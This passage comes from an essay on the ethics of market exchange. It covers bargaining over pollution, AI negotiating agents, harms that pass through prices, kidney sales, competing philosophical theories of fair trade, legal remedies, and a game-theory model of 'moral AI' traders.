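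The neighbours could sign a contract under which nobody pays unless everyone does. This prevents free-riding, but one stubborn or confused person can ruin the plan. They could instead require only 900 signatures, with each signer paying 0.12. A neighbour then gains 0.03 by signing if exactly 899 others sign, but wastes 0.12 if 900 or more others do. Signing therefore makes sense only if the first possibility is more than four times as likely as the second. *Moral public goods are a big deal* (Forethought, 2026) modelled such contracts and found that they usually fail in groups of thousands or more unless the gains are enormous.

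Most of the evidence suggests that bargaining works best among a few well-informed people with clear rights. In a 1982 experiment that Deryugina and colleagues describe, groups of two or three people bargained over how to divide cash. When everyone knew the payoffs and one person had the right to choose, the groups reached the largest combined payoff in 89.5 percent of 114 decisions. They did much worse with limited information and shared control. Among oil companies drilling into the same field, groups of four or five could agree on how to share it, groups of ten to twelve could agree only to ask the state to step in, and larger groups couldn't agree on anything. Some later experiments found efficient bargains in larger groups, but in a laboratory, experimenters set clear rights and enforce every contract.

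Large deals do happen if somebody organises them. In 2002, American Electric Power bought all 90 houses in Cheshire, Ohio, after residents worried about ash from its power plant. It paid well above market value, and all 221 residents left. The residents' lawyers had threatened to sue, so the company was bargaining with people who might otherwise have won in court. Deryugina and colleagues add that the result was not necessarily efficient, because the company was the only buyer.

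Victims of pollution sometimes help pay to reduce it. A French potash mine dumped salt into the Rhine, which damaged farms and drinking water in the Netherlands. Under a 1972 agreement, the Netherlands paid 34 percent of the cost of reducing the pollution, France paid 30 percent, and Germany and Switzerland covered the rest. Even with only four governments involved, the dispute became serious enough that the Netherlands at one point recalled its ambassador to France.

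Coase recognized that bargaining can fail because finding the people affected, negotiating with them and checking that they keep their promises can cost more than the deal is worth. Smoke, for example, may affect "a vast number of people", and he accepted that the government might then do better by telling factories what they may burn.

### Letting AI agents bargain

Easier bargaining would solve part of the problem. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, suggests giving everyone an AI agent that knows their preferences and negotiates for them. A delivery truck's agent might pay a small fee to drive past the home of a child with asthma, or choose another route if that is cheaper. To deal with residents who hold out for more money, software could privately collect the lowest payment each would accept and combine these into a single offer. Krier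 accepts that courts would still have to enforce the deals and that who starts with which rights would have to be a political decision.

The proposal could work well for noise, parking and other small disputes in which the people affected are easy to find, but it is less convincing for a mill with a thousand neighbours. A reader on the website of the essay's publisher, the Cosmos Institute, objected that someone with a more powerful agent could cheat the payment system, so the rich might do better still. Krier would give poor people vouchers for agents, but while these would help them take part, they wouldn't make their agents equally good. In *The Coasean Singularity*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect agents to make bargaining much easier, but warn that messages that take little effort to send can swamp the people who receive them, as when AI-written applications flood an employer. They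 add that greater efficiency doesn't determine who gets the gains. Easier bargaining also does little about free riding, because each neighbour's agent may correctly advise that neighbour to let the others pay. Forethought argues that the problem might survive even among superintelligent bargainers, since someone who expects to be asked for money could alter their own preferences so that they truly no longer care about clean air.

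### Harms through prices

The mill's smoke damages lungs and laundry, but other deals hurt outsiders only by changing what they pay or earn. Suppose a town eats 100 loaves a day and new residents push the price from $2 to $3. The old residents lose about $100 a day, but the bakers gain about as much, whereas nobody gets a loaf that smoke has ruined. This is why harms through prices don't by themselves make a competitive market inefficient.

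Philosophers have mostly thought that such harms don't count morally. In *Market harms and market benefits*, Wilkinson quotes an example from Judith Jarvis Thomson, in which an inventor finds a way to make lace cheaply by machine and so reduces the value of a rival's lace. Thomson thinks the inventor plainly violates no right. Ronald Dworkin compared people in a market to swimmers in separate lanes, and argued that nobody could lead a life if merely outcompeting others were forbidden.

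Wilkinson agrees about cases like these, where the stakes are low, the winner gains about as much as the loser loses, and the loser was trying to do the same to the winner. But buyers who push up the price of food may be competing with people who will go hungry if they are outbid. In Bengal in 1943, hoarding, panic buying and speculation helped drive up the price of rice, and about 3 million people died in the famine. Historians disagree about how short of rice Bengal was, but many of the dead starved because they couldn't pay for it. Each hoarder bought from a willing seller, and sellers gained whatever buyers lost through the higher price, but those gains didn't cancel out the harm to the people who starved.

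Wilkinson also discusses the food crisis of 2007 and 2008, when the prices of wheat, rice and other staples rose sharply even though the 2008 wheat harvest was the largest to date. The rise pushed 40 million people into hunger and set off riots in more than thirty countries. Wilkinson puts much of the blame on wealthy investors who bought food commodities as a safe investment. Economists disagree about how much these investors contributed to the rise compared with biofuels, oil prices and export bans, so this case is less clear than the Bengal case.

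Higher prices can also help the poor. As Western shoppers began buying quinoa, its price rose from $350 a tonne to a peak of $2,770, and journalists worried that Peruvians and Bolivians could no longer afford a traditional food. But the farmers who grew it were among the poorest people in those countries, and Peruvians who ate it earned about three times as much as the farmers on average. If a dollar is worth a third as much to someone three times as rich, each dollar that moved from these consumers to farmers did the farmers three times as much good as it did the consumers harm. Economists found that even the local consumers, as a group, became better off because of the money coming into their communities.

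A single shopper's effect on prices seems too small to matter, but it falls on everyone in the market. Wilkinson estimates the amount that moves from other buyers to producers as

amount moved ≈ amount spent ÷ (elasticity of supply + elasticity of demand)

The elasticities measure how strongly producers and buyers respond to a change in price, and both are given as positive numbers here. For quinoa, the elasticity is about 0.43 for producers and at most 0.29 for buyers. If people buy a million kilos at $1 each and somebody spends an extra $10, the price rises by only about a thousandth of a cent per kilo, but this adds up to about $13.90 over a million kilos. In practice, most purchases won't change the price at all, and a few will push it up by a whole step. Wilkinson argues that a one in a thousand chance of causing a thousand times the effect has the same effect on average.

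| $10 spent on | Who usually grows it | Who usually eats it | Expected amount moved from buyers to producers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinoa | Poorer people | Richer people | At least $13.90 |
| Bananas | Poorer people | Richer people | $10.64 to $13.51 |
| Wheat | Richer people | Poorer people | $4.92 to $66.67 |

Wilkinson concludes that shoppers who like quinoa and wheat equally are morally required to buy quinoa. One might object that people who pay the higher price for wheat have consented to it. Wilkinson replies that poor people buying staple food have no real alternative. A simpler reply is that someone who agrees to buy bread at $3 hasn't agreed to the rise from $2.

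The general argument is convincing, but the shopping advice is less so. Wilkinson guesses how rich people are from the countries where they grow or eat each food, yet China and India are among the largest wheat producers and Italy is among the main consumers. The figures also apply only to money that reaches producers. Growers and their workers receive about 12 percent of what shoppers pay for bananas, or about $1.20 of a $10 purchase.

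In some markets, the money some people lose through prices isn't even matched by what others gain. A cartel costs its buyers more than it earns its members, and in Akerlof's used-car market each bad car helps drive out good ones. As Krier notes, the economists Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1986 that externalities are the norm, because information is imperfect and many markets are missing.

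### The landlord and the kidney

An argument against legal kidney sales depends on the same kind of price change. Suppose every tenant in a town earns 150,000 over the length of a lease, pays 100,000 in rent, and has just enough left to live on. Kidney sales then become legal at a price of 20,000. The first tenant to sell is 20,000 richer. But once the landlord realises that any tenant can raise this money, the landlord increases the rent by 20,000:

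| Tenant | Rent | Money from kidney | Left to live on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before kidney sales | 100,000 | 0 | 50,000 |
| First seller, at the old rent | 100,000 | 20,000 | 70,000 |
| Seller, at the new rent | 120,000 | 20,000 | 50,000 |
| Tenant who won't sell | 120,000 | 0 | 30,000 |

Tenants who sell a kidney lose it and end up with no more money than before. Those who refuse are worse off than if nobody had been able to sell. Once the rent has risen, each tenant has good reason to sell, and stopping any one of them would only make that person worse off. The harm can't be seen by looking at any single sale, which is also true when someone corners a market.

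The landlord needs a lot of market power to raise the rent this much, though. If tenants can move to another building, or developers can put up new ones, competition will keep the rent down. Nearly all the tenants must also be able to sell a kidney. Poor people far outnumber patients who need one, so most tenants wouldn't find a buyer, and a landlord who charged an extra 20,000 would end up with empty flats. The argument also leaves out the patients, some of whom would die without a transplant.

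The same reasoning would count against anything that gives all the tenants more money, including a pay rise. But if a landlord takes a pay rise through higher rent, the tenants end up about where they started, whereas tenants who have sold a kidney can't get it back. So the argument is a good reason to look at rents before predicting that kidney sales will make poor people richer, but it doesn't show that the sales would generally make them poorer.

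### Outsiders who cannot bargain

Some of the people and animals affected by a deal couldn't bargain over it even if negotiating were effortless and nobody held out. When a farmer and a supermarket agree on a price for eggs, the hens can't ask for bigger cages. A coal plant can pay its neighbours to put up with smoke, but it can't buy permission to warm the climate from people who will be born in 2150.

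Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, argues that weakness alone doesn't prevent trade, which suggests that it doesn't fully explain why these outsiders get nothing. Ants could clean the insides of pipes, keep pests off crops or look for leaks inside walls, and people can't get these services by force. Grace guesses that a colony of a million ants could keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean for about $5 of sugar a day. People don't hire ants because they can't tell the ants what to do or promise to pay them. AI systems can talk to us, so Grace questions the claim that powerful ones wouldn't trade with people, just as people don't trade with ants.

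Communication would make a deal possible without making it a good one. Suppose a homeowner could tell the ants in the kitchen to move to the garden. If the homeowner would otherwise poison them, the ants are better off accepting any offer that lets them live, so they have very little to bargain with. The homeowner could also offer a plate of honey, as Grace suggests, but wouldn't need to.

This leads to a broader objection to theories, including Gauthier's, that try to derive morality from what self-interested people would agree to. Such theories make a person's moral standing depend on power. Suppose a strong man can gain 2 by trading with a weaker neighbour, or 3 by driving him off his land and leaving him to starve. If the strong man cares only about himself, he has no reason to accept a rule against the second option. The less the neighbour can offer in trade, the smaller the gain needed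 to make starving him worthwhile. Those who can offer nothing, such as animals, people with severe disabilities and people not yet born, have no protection. Yet their inability to trade or retaliate doesn't seem to make hurting them any less wrong.

People who care about these outsiders can bargain for them, as Victoria did when she paid for Paul to stop eating meat. But they run into the free-rider problem too. Suppose a farmer saves 100 by keeping hens in cages, and each of 1,000 people would pay up to 0.15 to have them let out. Together they value this at 150, but each would rather the others paid, as with the mill. Forethought calls things that many people want for moral reasons "moral public goods", and thinks taxes are the most reliable way to fund them. Taxes work only if enough voters care, and if nobody with money or a vote cares about the hens, neither bargaining nor taxes will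 protect them, however much they suffer.

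## Which rules to add to consent

Hens can't consent, so requiring more consent won't protect them. We need other moral rules to protect them and to deal with robbers, blackmailers and people who sell anchors in a storm. Philosophers have proposed several general theories of what to add. Some theories add almost nothing to consent, while others replace it with a different test.

### If you may do it for free

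Brennan and Jaworski (2015), in *If You May Do It for Free, You May Do It for Money*, add the fewest rules to consent. They think a sale is wrong only when something other than the selling makes it wrong. Nobody should sell child pornography, for example, because nobody should have it. Other sales are wrong because they break a duty unrelated to the kind of thing for sale, as when Kevin promises Jane that he won't sell any of his vintage cameras and then sells one behind her back, or when a shop sells a baseball bat to a man who has just announced that he will beat his girlfriend to death with it. But Brennan and Jaworski think people may sell any kind of thing they may own and give away. They would let people sell kidneys, places in a queue and even votes.

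This usefully challenges anyone who finds such sales degrading to explain what the money changes. But the principle doesn't settle how much the seller may charge. If a captain may give away a spare anchor, he may also sell it, but it remains unclear whether he may charge 9,999 for it.

Threats are harder for the principle to handle. Everyone may refrain from murder for free, but nobody may charge $10 for refraining, an example from the title of a 2016 article by Brennan and Jaworski. One reply is that threatening murder is wrong whether or not money changes hands. That reply doesn't work so easily for Clara, who may be free to tell Martin's wife. If asking for money breaks some other duty, a defender of the theory needs to say which one, and if every awkward case can count as such a breach, the principle rules out very little. In Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Commentary on Markets Without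 Limits* (2016), the philosopher James Stacey Taylor argues that Brennan and Jaworski defend three different views without realising it, and that two of them have counterexamples.

Brennan and Jaworski (2017), in *If You Can Reply for Money, You Can Reply for Free*, describe their case as largely negative. They presume that voluntary trades that benefit both sides are permissible, then try to answer the objections. Their case therefore depends heavily on what "voluntary" means.

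### Five conditions for a voluntary exchange

The strict definition that Guzmán and Munger gave in 2014 has five conditions: ownership; the ability to transfer what is traded; no deception, compulsion, addiction or insanity; no large uncompensated effects on outsiders, apart from effects through prices; and no threats of direct harm. They count revealing an embarrassing secret as direct harm, so the condition about threats covers Clara as well as the robber. The list handles most of the hard cases but explains few of them. The condition about outsiders is a rule against harming them and has little to do with whether the traders chose freely. Smoke from a mill, for example, doesn't make the mill's customers any less willing to buy. The condition about ownership needs a theory of property, and the list rules out blackmail without explaining why it is wrong.

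The definition also permits a monopolist's price and a desperate captain's bargain. Guzmán and Munger address the captain's bargain with their separate model of bargaining power.

### Heath on the purpose of competition

In *An Adversarial Ethic for Business*, Heath argues that society makes sellers compete because other people benefit. Sellers would all earn more if none of them cut prices, just as runners would all have easier lives if none of them trained. But competition gives buyers lower prices and spectators faster races. People can also learn from prices how scarce things are.

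Heath thinks these benefits excuse conduct that would be unkind elsewhere, such as taking a rival's customers, but they don't excuse methods that fail to produce the benefits. Training makes a race better, but taking steroids or having a rival skater attacked doesn't. Similarly, a company may beat its rivals by making things more cheaply, but not by hiding defects, pushing costs onto outsiders or using market power. Heath's main rule is that companies must not exploit market failures, even legally. A company that labels its food "now fat free" when it never contained fat hasn't lied, but it profits from customers' ignorance. Heath allows hard bargaining and aggressive pricing, but he forbids companies to use loopholes or lobby against laws that would correct a market failure.

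Efficiency is hard to aim at and not enough. Endörfer and Larue (2022), in *What's the Point of Efficiency?*, imagine a factory whose customers live downstream. Some pollution might be worth it to them if it makes the goods cheaper, so the efficient amount may not be zero, and the factory's managers can't work out that amount without knowing how much each customer values clean water. If Heath instead requires only that a deal benefit both sides, a monopolist meets that standard, because its customers still gain.

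Their other example involves no market failure. Ann grows red apples and Bob grows blue ones. Red apples go out of fashion, and Ann, who has no savings, starves. This outcome can be efficient. *Between Market Failures and Justice Failures* (Blunden 2022) discusses Abraham Singer's proposal to add duties based on equality to Heath's list. Anyone who adds such duties is no longer deriving business ethics from efficiency alone.

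### Rules that people would accept

Gauthier and the philosopher T. M. Scanlon both ask what rules people would accept, but they imagine very different people.

Gauthier's bargainers are self-interested and start from a fair position. Roughly, a starting position is fair if nobody has improved their own position by making someone else worse off than if the two had never met. Ada's power to destroy Ben's goods raised her share from 50 to 65, but in Gauthier's bargain that power has no effect, and they split the 100 equally. From a fair start, each side gives up the same fraction of the most it could hope to gain. That makes the fair price of the anchor 5,050, so 9,999 is unfair, although the fair price still rises with the captain's desperation.

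The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to theories of this kind on the grounds that a hypothetical contract is not a contract. Suppose William would have sold the sculpture for $1,050 on Monday if Samantha had asked. On Tuesday he learns that a museum will pay $5,000. Samantha can't demand the sculpture for $1,050 just because he would have agreed to that price on Monday. Gauthier has to explain why a selfish person should keep to a bargain nobody made when he could do better by ignoring it. His theory also leaves out people who have nothing to offer.

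In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon imagines people who want to find principles that others could not reasonably reject. An act is wrong if every principle that allows it could reasonably be rejected by someone. The method is to compare the strongest complaint against each principle, giving a weak person's complaint as much weight as a strong person's. If rescuers may charge anything, a captain in trouble may lose everything they own. If rescuers may charge only their costs and a decent reward, the rescuers lose a windfall. The captain's complaint is much stronger, so the principle that lets rescuers charge anything fails.

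Scanlon's test depends heavily on which complaints count as reasonable, and a libertarian and a socialist will disagree about that. The test also compares complaints one person at a time, which creates a problem when harm is spread over many people. Suppose a mill's owner would lose 100 by closing it, while each of 1,000 neighbours loses 0.15 from its smoke. No neighbour's complaint comes close to the owner's, so the mill apparently may run, although the neighbours lose 150 in total.

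### Satz on harmful markets

Satz judges whole markets rather than single deals. In *Noxious Markets*, she gives four marks of a harmful one:

- People in the market know too little about what they are agreeing to, or others agree on their behalf, as parents do when they send a child to work.
- Some of them are so vulnerable that they will accept almost any terms.
- The market does extreme harm to individuals, for example by leaving them destitute.
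- It does extreme harm to society, by undermining people's ability to deal with each other as equals.

The fourth mark sets Satz furthest apart from the economists. She quotes James Tobin's remark that any good second-year graduate student could prove that selling votes benefits both buyers and sellers. One vote almost never decides an election, so a voter loses little by selling it for $100, but anyone who buys enough votes can run the country. Satz thinks democracy depends on forbidding such sales, even when the sellers are willing.

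Semrau (2024), in *Are Markets Amenable to Consequentialist Evaluation?*, objects that nobody can separate one market's effects from another's. Satz blames the trade in conflict diamonds for prolonging civil wars. But the money does no harm until someone buys weapons with it, so perhaps the weapons market is to blame. If the diamond buyer got the money by selling a house, it is hard to say why the housing market isn't to blame too. Semrau accepts that we can identify the effects of a change in the law, because we can ask what would have happened without it. The objection therefore damages Satz's theory as a way of sorting good markets from bad ones, but she could still use her four marks to judge whether a new law would improve things.

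### Where the theories disagree

The table applies the theories to seven cases: lamps at 60, the anchor at 9,999, the robber, Clara's demand for $5,000, cigarettes, the false claim about a famous artist, and the smoke that harms 1,000 neighbours. "Yes" means the theory condemns the seller or the person making the demand. Many entries are inferences, since these exact cases don't appear in the original texts.

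| Case | Brennan and Jaworski | Five conditions | Heath | Gauthier | Scanlon | Satz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly price | No | No | Yes | Yes | Depends | Depends |
| Rescue price | No | No | Depends | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Robbery | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not a market |
| Blackmail | Depends | Yes | Depends | Yes | Yes | Depends |
| Addictive product | Depends | Yes | Depends | Depends | Depends | Yes |
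| Lie | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pollution | Depends | Depends | Yes | Yes | Depends | Depends |

All six condemn deceptive sales, and they disagree most about prices and about products that work against what their buyers want. Brennan and Jaworski would ask whether a person may give cigarettes away. Satz would ask whether smokers understand the risks, and would worry about a monopoly only if people badly needed the product. Gauthier's bargainers pursue whatever they want, so his theory offers little guidance when the wants themselves are the problem.

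Heath's account has gaps because it relies on efficiency. The ship that needs the anchor gets it whether the price is 100 or 9,999, so the higher price wastes nothing. Clara also wasted no effort, since she found out about the affair by chance.

Personalised prices show the same gap more clearly. If the lamp company charges each buyer the most they would pay, it wastes no possible gains, but it keeps them all. Heath's rules seem to forbid this, because the company needs market power to do it. But the rules exist because market failures waste possible gains, and personalised prices end that waste. Steinberg (2019), in *Big Data and Personalized Pricing*, concludes that Heath's approach needs another principle, that sellers must not unfairly deprive consumers of their ability to benefit from the market. That seems right, but it is a principle about who gets the gains, and Heath hoped to avoid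 such principles.

Heath has a partial reply. *Costly Price Discrimination* argues that charging each buyer the most they would pay can be wasteful when doing so costs money. Suppose the lamp company must spend 1,000 to find out what each buyer would pay. It still makes 2,200 after that expense, more than the 1,600 it earned by charging everyone 60, so it goes ahead. But the total gain falls from 2,400 to 2,200. If the information costs less than 800, the total gain rises instead, and there is no efficiency objection.

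### Choosing a legal tool

Even when a deal is wrong, a law against it may make things worse. Satz and Semrau agree that lawmakers should compare each possible law with what would happen without it.

The mildest tool is to let people make a deal but refuse to enforce it. This suits deals whose effects are hard to foresee. Satz's example is a woman who agrees to bear a child for a couple. If she has never been pregnant, she may not know what giving up the baby will be like, and her earlier agreement is a weak reason to force her to do it. But her promise is worth less to the couple if courts won't enforce it, so they might offer her less, or hold back most of the money until she hands over the child.

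Price limits work best against a seller with market power whose costs the government knows. A price limit of 40 per lamp would raise sales from 40 lamps to 60 and the buyers' gain from 800 to 1,800, and the company would still make a profit of 1,200. A limit of 19 would end production, since each lamp costs 20 to make. A limit might also lead the company to make worse lamps. Wage floors carry similar risks for workers.

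Disclosure rules help people who lack information about a trade, such as the buyer of a car with a failing gearbox. They wouldn't help a starving peasant who sells a kidney, because he already understands the sale. They can even hurt buyers if a seller buries the warning in a forty-page contract and then dismisses complaints by pointing to the buyer's signature.

A waiting period helps people whose wants change at the moment of purchase. The buyer with present bias would have refused the harmful product a day in advance, so requiring the shop to wait a day before delivering would prevent the purchase. But the same delay could be disastrous for someone who needs a loan tonight to buy medicine. A delay also doesn't help buyers facing a monopoly, which will still be the only seller tomorrow.

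Taxes suit harms that fall on many people, because nobody has to get 1,000 people to sign an agreement. Suppose the mill gains 100 by running. If its smoke does 60 of harm, a tax of 60 lets it keep running, but if the smoke does 150 of harm, a tax of 150 makes it shut down. In the first case, the neighbours still breathe the smoke, and they get nothing unless the government passes the tax money on to them. A cigarette tax helps smokers who cut down, but those who can't cut down pay more, which hurts most if they are poor.

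Bans make the most sense when no change in the terms would make the deal acceptable, as with fraud or bonded labour. If people keep buying, a ban can hurt the people it was supposed to help. In *If You May Do It for Free, You May Do It for Money*, Brennan and Jaworski point out that an illegal drug may contain dangerous impurities, while a legal supplier has to worry about lawsuits. Satz thinks that closing the market in women's sexual labour could make things worse for the women in it, and that regulation might free them from pimps. Banning kidney sales leaves the peasant's family starving unless someone feeds them.

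None of these tools makes everyone better off. Rauterberg (2016) notes in *The Corporation's Place in Society* that even a law against fraud makes con artists worse off. So we can't choose among the tools by looking for one everybody would agree to. We have to decide whose losses matter, and it's easy to decide that a con artist's lost income doesn't.

### Whether restraint survives competition

No law covers everything, so preventing abuses depends partly on traders holding back when they could get away with more, even though their rivals may not. In 1994, Hungarian paprika makers were adding ground-up old paint, much of it containing lead, to improve the spice's colour. The practice was so common that officials had to order all the paprika in the country off the shelves. Heath uses the case to explain that cheating spreads because makers who sell duller paprika lose customers to those who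 add paint.

Heath admits that competition would probably stop any company from following all his rules in the near term. Endörfer and Larue quote his later claim that a company that did so alone "would be quickly eliminated from the marketplace". Heath thinks this pressure can excuse a company's conduct without making it right. In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a reviewer of his later book, *Morality, Competition, and the Firm*, asks why a company would give up legal profits for the sake of efficiency. The rule against lobbying is easier to follow than the others, because a law that binds every paprika maker doesn't put the honest ones at a disadvantage.

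Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, model what happens to people who give up the ability to cheat. Pairs of strangers meet once and deal through AI agents, and each side can cooperate or cheat. In the paper's illustrative numbers, each side gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Some people are selfish. The others get an extra 3 units of satisfaction when both sides cooperate, so they would rather cooperate with a cooperator than cheat one. But they can't tell which type of person they are dealing with, so they cooperate only if they think the other side is at least 50% likely to cooperate.

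Anyone may also choose a "moral" AI that is unable to cheat, and the other side can see this choice before acting. If a third of the people are cooperative, everyone cheats when the moral AI is unavailable. When it is available, 60 percent of the cooperative people adopt it. Other cooperative people then cooperate with these adopters, but selfish people cheat them. On average, selfish people earn 1.8 and cooperative people 1.16, leaving out the extra satisfaction.

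Ao and Wu assume that whichever type earns more becomes more common over time. The cooperative share therefore falls, and fewer people use the moral AI, until the share reaches one sixth. At that point nobody uses the AI and everyone cheats again. If the moral AI had never existed, the cooperative share would have stayed at a third. The problem is smaller when the AI is harder to recognise. If people could see each other's choice only half the time, nobody in this example would adopt the AI, and the cooperative share would not start to fall.

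This result depends on people having to deal with whoever they meet. If they can refuse, there is a stable outcome in which everyone, including the selfish, uses the moral AI and refuses to deal with anyone who doesn't. They all earn 3, and the cooperative share stops falling. Ao and Wu also find stable outcomes in which selfish people still do better than others, so the right to refuse makes the cooperative outcome possible but doesn't guarantee it.

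The moral AI in the model is also a strange moral trader, because it cooperates even with someone it can see is free to cheat. A shopkeeper can refuse credit to a known swindler and still be honest. Most real traders can turn people away and remember who cheated them, so their prospects are better than the basic model suggests, provided they can spot the cheating. Hungarian shoppers couldn't see the lead in their paprika, so they couldn't reward the makers who left it out.
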